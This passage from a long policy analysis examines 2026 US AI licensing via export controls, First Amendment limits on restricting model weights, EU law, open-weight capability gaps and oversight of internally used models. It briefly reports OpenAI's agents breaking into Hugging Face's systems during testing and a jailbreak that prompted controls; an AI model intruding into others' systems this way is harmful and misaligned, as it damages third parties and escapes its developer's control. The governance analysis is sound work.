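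Twelve days later, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, quotes the report in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He considers this important because government approval had become a normal step before a public release.

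OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 followed the executive order's procedure fairly closely, giving early access first to the government and then to trusted partners. But the order's benchmark was not due until August 1. Officials did not publish whatever test they used to decide that the model needed a limited release.

### The secret framework and the September accord

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed some of what outsiders could not find out: which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether a company that joined could still share its models with other governments.

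The last question matters to countries such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests new models, while the first matters to every developer. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise of keeping the benchmark classified but publishing a threshold, based on compute or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. The threshold would also help investors and customers, who might otherwise learn about a review only when a release was late.

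On September 29 Trump signed another executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The same day SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate safety accord. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

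The accord governs companies instead of models, but it has no regulator. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

It had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

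These promises are easier to check than the original accord, because an outsider can at least ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company could meet every deadline and learn little about whether its models are safe. The auditors don't have to finish their work by any set date, and 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the news site Semafor, notes that the "critical areas" the new controls should monitor are not yet fully defined.

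### An improvised license or a voluntary security measure?

Conner argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. The administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It does so mostly in secret and without a law from Congress. Conner says the framework is voluntary "in name only" because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026), a law institute in New York, called the ban on Fable chaotic and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

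The administration describes its policy as a security program that leaves companies free. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country ahead in AI. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks of controls working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

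The facts support the administration on speed. It cleared GPT-5.6 in 12 days and Fable in 18, and organizations that run critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 while the public had neither model. Under S. 5616, a first review alone could have taken 95 days. A government that believed it had found a serious weakness in a model already on sale could not reasonably have waited for Congress to create an agency.

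The June order and the September accord were voluntary as written, but the June 12 letter was mandatory, because a company that ignored it would have broken the law. For those 18 days the United States had an ordinary license requirement, although it covered only two models and only foreign users. Conner calls this a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to create mandatory licensing. The contradiction is more a matter of policy than of text, because the clause only establishes that its own section does not authorize licensing, and another section preserves the powers agencies already have. Whether export law gave the Commerce Department the power to impose the requirement is a separate question, which one of Anthropic's customers has taken to court.

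GPT-5.6 falls in between. The government asked for a limited release, OpenAI agreed although it would have preferred an open launch, and officials later cleared a wider one. Nobody has produced evidence of an order or a threat. Conner is certain that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment. That is an inference, but a reasonable one, since the controls on Fable were still in force when OpenAI complied. It is also consistent with OpenAI's explanation that cooperating was the quickest way to a broad release.

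Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. If that request came before the letter, Anthropic was compelled to act after refusing to do so voluntarily, which bears on how free the companies were.

It is less clear whether the government singled Anthropic out. The Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" in February, after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security says this history led some people to suspect a grudge. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could do the same work strengthens that suspicion. But officials also restricted OpenAI's next model, and they let Fable return after a technical repair. Conner himself accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos.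 The evidence shows that the process allowed favoritism, but not that favoritism explains the result.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, but in June it objected that this power should come from a statute and a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak. By the end of the month it had taken a warmer tone. Bove notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the government could have interfered.

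### The two systems compared

| | China | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public service that could sway opinion | A classified cyber test under the order; a reported jailbreak in Fable's case |
| Openness | Public rules, pass marks and list of accepted services | Public order, but secret benchmark, threshold and framework |
| Delay | Often months, before launch | 18 days for Fable, after launch; 12 for GPT-5.6, between limited and wider release |
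| Appeal | No special procedure; a company can change its model and apply again | None in the order; a customer has sued over the export controls |
| Room for favoritism | Officials run their own tests and need not hurry | Officials can write to one company alone and help choose who gets a model early |

The American trigger, which is based on capability, better fits the dangers that most supporters of licensing fear. The political views a chatbot expresses do not affect whether it can break into a power company's computers. But the US government used its strongest power before its benchmark was due, in response to a report about one model's filters. The events of June therefore provide little evidence of how well a capability threshold works.

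China has published more about its AI test than the United States has, although its government is generally far more secretive. A Chinese company can read the pass marks, write its own questions and estimate its result before it applies. The officials' own questions are not public, however, and the company that failed in 2024 had to guess why. American developers do not have even a published threshold. Some secrecy is easier to justify in the American case because a list of test attacks could help attackers, but that does not justify hiding the deadlines, the definition of a covered model or how a company can object.

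Delays are harder to compare. The American figures come from only two models, both from large companies that could get a cabinet secretary's attention. A small developer might have waited longer, and so might any developer if ten companies had needed answers in the same month. The Chinese wait is longer, but it comes before launch, when nobody depends on the service yet. But Fable's customers lost a product they were already using, with no notice.

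Both systems allow officials to favor some companies over others. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was holding up AI services that Apple planned to offer in China with Alibaba, and linked the delay to the trade dispute with Washington. If so, the delay was unrelated to how Apple's chatbot answered questions. Conner imagines an American equivalent in which a president delays one developer's model but approves one from a rival in which his family has invested, or makes only one of the two political parties a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that either has happened.

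The choice of trusted partners could distort competition even if officials are honest. Ropes & Gray warns that choosing partners may create a tier of companies with early access to the most capable models. A bank on the list could repair its software weeks before a competitor left off it. When the government partly restored access to Mythos 5 in June, every organization it approved was American. Anthropic's foreign partners in the same defensive program were still waiting when the controls ended.

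## Would a license requirement survive in court?

The US government took Fable and Mythos offline under a 2018 export law, and no court ruled on whether it had the power to do so. A license requirement passed by Congress would be easier to defend in court, but developers could still challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how US courts might treat AI licensing and notes that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), which summarizes the same project, calls the analysis a starting point for future work.

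### Are model weights speech?

A prior restraint is an official order or rule that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". In a rare exception, a federal judge in 1979 barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information.

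Requiring a license to speak is also a prior restraint, so the outcome depends heavily on whether publishing weights counts as speech. The nearest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s anyone who wanted to export encryption software needed a license, and posting it on the internet could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favor. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be expression, and that the license rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Other judges may find the opinion persuasive but don't have to follow it.

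In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, but said judges should also consider what the code can do. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) went further. Eric Corley's magazine had posted a program that broke DVD copy protection. The court accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did on a computer, not what it told a reader.

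Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code because nobody can read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say the *Bernstein* court denied object code protection. But the panel expressly gave no opinion on object code, so the case supports their argument less than they suggest. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write, discuss and teach.

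An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it accepts that this is contestable. Mark and Scher explain the difficulty by comparing a model with a skyscraper. An architect can usually separate the parts of a building that hold it up from those that express something, whereas the function of a language model is to produce expression.

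In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) argues that a chatbot's answer is not the speech of its user or its developer, since it may say something that neither of them thought of or agrees with. He adds that the First Amendment still applies, less strictly, to rules on tools that help people speak. The lack of a protected speaker also does not settle the matter, because listeners have rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it.

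This last point probably matters more than whether weights themselves are speech. Ink is not speech, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A court could similarly decide that weights are only a tool and still closely examine a law that controls who may distribute them.

### What the government would have to prove

Judges apply a stricter or looser test depending on how a law affects speech.

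| How the court sees the rule | Test | What the government must show | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not burden speech | Rational basis | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim | A security license for data centers |
| It burdens speech, but because of what the model can do | Intermediate scrutiny | An important aim, and a burden on speech not much greater than necessary | Approval that depends on whether a model can break into computers |
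| It targets what the model says | Strict scrutiny | A compelling aim and a rule narrowly tailored to it | Approval that depends on whether a model refuses certain topics |

A license based on cyber capability has a good chance of getting the middle test. Another essay in Lawfare points out that courts have repeatedly upheld limits on source code because of what the code does, and that weights are much less expressive than code. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which a judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. They also cite decisions upholding restrictions on computer files for making untraceable guns.

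A license condition about biological weapons is more likely to face strict scrutiny, because the danger lies in text the model might produce and officials would test for it by reading the model's answers. Safety training can also change a model's political slant, so a developer could argue that even a test limited to weapons affects other speech.

Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful ways of resolving disputes. The government did not have to prove that the training would lead to a particular attack. But the ruling covered only help given in coordination with those groups or under their direction, and left people free to speak independently. The comparison is imperfect because a developer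 who publishes weights for everyone is not working with terrorists.

A judge would probably accept preventing a pandemic as a compelling aim. The government would have more difficulty showing that nothing less restrictive would work. A developer could point to the screening of DNA orders, which doesn't restrict anyone's speech, and the government would need evidence that screening is not enough. The evidence on loss of control is more disputed, and Mark and Scher expect some judges to find the danger too abstract.

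License conditions on a model's opinions would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of the documents that set out a model's values runs into the First Amendment. An American agency therefore could not safely copy China's political tests. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

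### The safeguards that apply to censors

Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, was convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and held that a system for approving films must meet three conditions. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is not protected by the First Amendment. Any ban before the court decides can last only for a short, fixed period. The court must decide promptly. As a possible model, the justices described a New York procedure with a hearing one day after the parties had set out their cases and a ruling within two days after the hearing ended.

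These safeguards do not apply to every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require them for large gatherings in a park, because the city granted permits without considering what people would say. The Court still required that officials have adequate standards to follow and that courts be able to review their decisions. A license based purely on capability might need to meet only those two requirements.

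Nobody knows yet which group of cases an AI license would fall into. That uncertainty supports Vagle's advice to build in free-speech protections anyway. S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill that would have let the Commerce Department block a release, might have to change a lot to meet the strictest version of those protections.

1. *Standards.* Officials would have decided whether a developer's safeguards were sufficient. A safer law would define the dangerous ability and the amount of added risk that justifies a refusal.
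2. *Deadline.* The two reviews and the appeal could have lasted 280 days. Under *Freedman*, the developer should be free to release the model soon after it applies unless the government goes to court.
3. *Burden of proof.* The developer would have run the test and submitted the evidence. It could still do that, but the government would have to prove to a judge that the release was dangerous enough to stop.
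4. *Review.* The bill's own appeals ended with the Secretary of Commerce. A safer law would send any refusal straight to a court, with its own deadline for a decision.

If Congress gave the agency 30 days to test a model, five days to file in court if it objected, and the judge another 30 days to rule, the developer would wait at most 65 days, not counting any appeal. A judge could hear evidence about software attacks in private, as courts already do with classified material. Whether 65 days is short enough is uncertain, because testing a frontier model would take a judge longer than the two hours needed to watch a film.

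The burden of proof is a more serious problem for supporters of licensing. Many of them want a license because it would keep a model off the market if its safety were in doubt, but under *Freedman* the government would have to allow the release of such a model. A scheme with all three safeguards would work more like a government power to block dangerous models than like the approval of vaccines. The temporary hold would still be valuable for open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released.

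Revoking a license raises the separate issue of due process. The government normally has to give the holder notice and a hearing first, though in an emergency it can act at once and hold the hearing soon afterwards. Mark and Scher think due process is a small obstacle overall, but advise lawmakers to state exactly what right a developer has to build or release a model and when that right begins.

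### Which agency has the power?

An agency has only the powers Congress gives it. For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. An agency also needs clear authorization from Congress for a decision of great economic and political importance. The Court applied this rule, called the major-questions doctrine, to power-plant emissions in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

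Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for AI models. They are very likely right about a general license. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission have broad powers over unfair business practices, but a court would be very unlikely to rule that those powers let an agency decide which frontier models Americans may use.

National security might be an exception to the major-questions doctrine. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. But declaring an emergency does not give the president unlimited power. In February 2026 the Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on sanctions, does not authorize tariffs.

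If Congress passed a licensing law, it could leave many details to the agency. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can let an agency define a term, as H.R. 10538 does with "advanced" AI, but it would still have to provide some principle to guide the definition. The agency would also usually have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before adopting it. Mark and Scher think these procedures are the largest legal obstacle to approval regulation, because they may be too slow for AI. Congress could exempt urgent changes to the threshold from these procedures, but developers would then have less chance to point out mistakes.

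### Export controls on a model sold as a service

The June 2026 controls show how hard it can be to fit AI into an older law. Export rules cover sending technology abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the rules fit model weights best. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

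Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone use a model is a "release". In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

The government's best reply is that a foreign company could train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review notes, however, that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat with Fable may not count as an export just because the answers could be used for distillation. The comparison helps Anthropic but is not decisive, because distillation can copy many of a model's abilities quite cheaply, so a judge might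 consider it the greater risk.

Rozenshtein also mentions a theory that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop something on the control list, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This theory would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover such use.

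According to Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a few countries, including China and Russia, yet it restricted foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a provision on temporary controls for emerging technology, which fits better. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

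The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, describes Legion as an American legal-technology company with Canadian developers. Legion sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable, which it needed to build and run its platform. In its complaint, quoted by War on the Rocks, Legion argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". The export law exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so challengers must mainly argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

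Legion also argued that a sanctions law could not authorize the order, because Congress has barred the president from using that law to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. No judge ruled on any of these arguments. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms that Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls.

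The government could therefore use the same power again. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, quotes the letter in which the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement. The letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress want Congress to write a proper procedure. The center's proposal would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

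Two rulings on government purchasing, a different power from licensing, suggest that judges may disagree about how far to trust the government on security. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic over the Defense Department's "supply-chain risk" designation and related bans (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind the measures "slim". In September, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the department's security reasons for excluding Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A court might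 be more demanding when officials stop sales to the public.

### Can the threshold be secret?

A law is too vague if people cannot find out what it forbids. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out penalties and findings against two television networks because regulators had not warned them that a single swear word or a moment of nudity could be indecent. A law is also too vague if it lets officials decide case by case whom to punish.

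The classified cyber test in Executive Order 14409 probably does not break this rule as long as participation is voluntary, because a developer that ignores the test commits no offense. If Congress made it a crime to release a covered model without a license but kept the definition of "covered" secret, a developer would have a strong objection. Congress could largely avoid this problem by letting developers ask in advance whether a model is covered, as the order does, and by making the answer binding on the government.

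The June letter was clear in this respect because it named the two models. The better objection is that no published standard explained why it named those two or told other developers how to avoid a similar letter. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about the review framework, as *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains. Winning the suit would make the framework easier to challenge but would not cancel it.

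### The smaller risks of a register

Companies could register a model without officials having to approve it, so a register mostly avoids the problem of prior restraint. Its main First Amendment risk is compelled speech, since companies would have to disclose information they might prefer to keep private. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require businesses to state plain facts about their products, but are stricter about rules that require them to state opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and dealt with hate speech and misinformation.

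By that standard, a form asking for a model's training compute, its size and the company's address carries little legal risk. A duty to explain publicly how the company weighs a small chance of catastrophe against a model's benefits is more open to challenge. Confidentiality helps but does not remove every objection. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities confidentially report their major donors to the state, because the state rarely used the information.

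A company could also object that the register takes its trade secrets. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned pesticide registration. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto's safety data could be property, and that the government might owe compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep secret. But Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress had announced that officials could disclose it. An AI register should therefore state from the beginning which entries will stay secret. There are still limits on the conditions a government can impose. In 2002 a federal appeals court stopped Massachusetts from publishing the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

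Two older cases show when a court might object to registration itself. In 2000 an appeals court ruled that the seller of a program telling customers when to trade currency futures could be required to register as a trading adviser. But in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a village's rule that people get a permit before going door to door to promote a cause, even though the permit was free and the clerk issued it routinely. A commercial AI developer is much more like the software seller. A hobbyist who wants to publish a model anonymously has a better argument against registration, though few hobbyists could train a frontier model.

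Hadfield's off switch would carry some of the legal risks of a license. If officials could suspend a model because it was dangerous, the developer could demand clear standards and a quick hearing. A licensing scheme would also have all the disclosure problems of a register, because applicants would have to submit much the same information and probably more.

### The European Union

In Europe, the legal dispute would be less about speech than about whether the EU has the power to act and has used it proportionately. The EU can make law only where its treaties allow. The AI Act rests mainly on the power to remove barriers to trade between member countries. In 2000 the EU's highest court annulled a tobacco advertising ban based on that power because much of the ban did little to help trade. A European license for frontier models would be easier to defend as a common rule for the single market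 than as a security measure, since the treaties leave national security to the member countries.

The measure would also have to be proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than necessary. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but allows proportionate limits on both. A license requirement would probably have a better chance in European courts than in American ones, because European judges usually give lawmakers wide discretion on complex technical questions and have no equivalent of the American presumption against prior restraints.

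When the European Commission designates a model as having systemic risk, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. It can also challenge the designation in court, normally within two months. In similar cases about online platforms, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, lost a challenge to its designation under the EU's digital competition law in about eight months, under a fast-track procedure. The online shop Zalando's challenge to its designation as a very large platform took more than two years and also failed. Going to court does not automatically suspend the duties, so a developer might have to comply with them for the whole commercial life of its model before a judge decided whether they applied.

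## Can the rules reach open, foreign and unreleased models?

A judge can order an American company to stop selling a model, but the order would do little about copies that people have already downloaded, developers in other countries, or models that officials don't know exist.

### Open weights after release

Nobody can recall published weights, so any effective control has to come before release. Two Chinese developers have tried this voluntarily. In August, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Moonshot AI reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The company offered the model through an API on October 24 and published the weights on November 4.

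The results so far are not encouraging. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Moonshot's model did about as well as Mythos 5 at attacking three simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Attacking a network takes more than writing exploits, so Moonshot's changes may have had some effect. But Mythos 5 is one of the two models the US government put under export controls in June. Anyone could download a model with similar ability on these tests less than five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few trusted organizations.

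Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data may work better for biology. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models then resisted extensive fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing information, though they could still use it when it was supplied in a prompt. Filtering is probably less useful against cyberattacks, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to attack it or fix it.

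### How much time a license could buy

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on the same 70 cyber tasks, which ranged from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on this test as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

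Other researchers have used different measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber index from Epoch AI, which also tracks the gap in general capability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models* combined 17 benchmarks, some of them private.

| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open models trail |
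|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various | 4–6 months on public benchmarks, 8–10 on private ones |

The best current estimate is that open models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber capability and three or four months in general capability. The general-capability figure could be too low if open developers tune their models to public tests. Such tuning might explain why the gap is larger on private benchmarks. AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the cyber gap has stayed about the same since July.

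If the government refused a license for a closed model, an open model with similar cyber capability would probably be available about half a year after the planned release. The full review and appeal process in S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, could have taken longer than that. The open model might take longer to arrive if open developers depend on distilling closed models, because they could not distill an unreleased one. Officials might also get more warning than these figures imply because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

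Requiring a license for American open-weight models alone would have even less effect. On December 3 the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Blocking Ergo would not have kept its level of general capability from anyone willing to use a Chinese model. It could also have deprived defenders of a useful tool. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

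### Developers in other countries

A government has little direct power over a company with no staff or property on its territory, but it can control what the company sells there. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers foreign models sold in Europe, and Hadfield's duty on buyers would work similarly. These rules are effective against developers that want the country's customers, but less effective against developers that give their weights away.

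Governments can also impose duties on app stores. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores there. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. Removing an app from stores can evidently push a foreign company to change a product, but people in both countries could still download DeepSeek's weights.

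Cloud companies could refuse to host unregistered models and could report customers who train very large ones. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs that might produce models useful for cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later. Such a rule would not cover a foreign developer that uses its own data centers or a cloud provider outside American control.

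Export controls on chips affect those developers too. The United States has required licenses to send the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. Only a few companies can make these chips, so it is hard for Chinese buyers to find another supplier. But some chips are smuggled. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The controls also restrict harmless and dangerous AI work alike, and give officials no information about a particular model. China still produces the best open-weight models. The gap between Chinese and leading US models might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can measure by how much.

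Governments could also recognize one another's decisions, as the United States and the EU do with inspections of many drug factories. This would be easier for a register than for a license, because a model's training compute is the same in every country, while recognizing a license means trusting another government's tests and its view of acceptable risk. Britain and the United States have some practice at testing together. In July their institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

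"International Governance of Civilian AI," a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell them chips. These restrictions would give other countries a strong reason to join, but only if the largest markets were already members.

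The United States and China do not seem close to such a system. The US testing center CAISI is now called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". China has been friendlier to international bodies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. But its filing rules do not cover models offered only abroad, and its developers keep publishing weights. American officials can test those models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but too late to influence their release.

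### Models that stay inside the company

A law that applies only once a model is released does not cover a company that uses its strongest model only internally. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, so a requirement to get a license before releasing a model would not have applied to them.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes federal rules for the internal use of models as well as their release. The rules would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would need safety plans that met federal standards, but not permission to train. In an emergency, officials could halt training or internal use for 72 hours, and would have to go to court within that time to extend the halt.

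ARI is particularly concerned about AI that does AI research, because it could speed up progress in every other dangerous field while people review less and less of its work. Developers would report confidentially every quarter how much of their computing went to autonomous research and what share of the results a person had checked. They would have four business days to report a major change. ARI would not allow penalties for a truthful report alone, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

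Officials could check such reports in several ways, starting with chip counts. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and might average 40 percent of that during training. At that rate, a company with 100,000 chips could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days, while one with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. Officials who knew where the chips were could concentrate on the company with more of them.

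A chip count can't show what the chips were used for, though. The 29-day run would use only about 8 percent of the computing the larger company's chips could do in a year. Officials would therefore also need usage records that account for nearly all the computing. Cloud providers already keep such records for billing, but a developer that owns its data centers would have to supply its own.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" suggests a way to verify a developer's records. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a detailed history of each training run. Inspectors could then check whether that history would have produced those weights. The plan also depends on tracking chips from the factory onward, and parts of it needed more research when Shavit proposed it.

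Inspectors and employees can learn things that computing records don't show, such as why a company trained a model and whether it followed its safety plan. ARI would give each developer a standing team of examiners, like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. A whistleblower's report could trigger an extra inspection. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report dangers.

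Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience comparing records with physical stocks, but AI verification has no similar public track record. Verification will also probably work better for training than for internal use, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

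### Who would do the checking?

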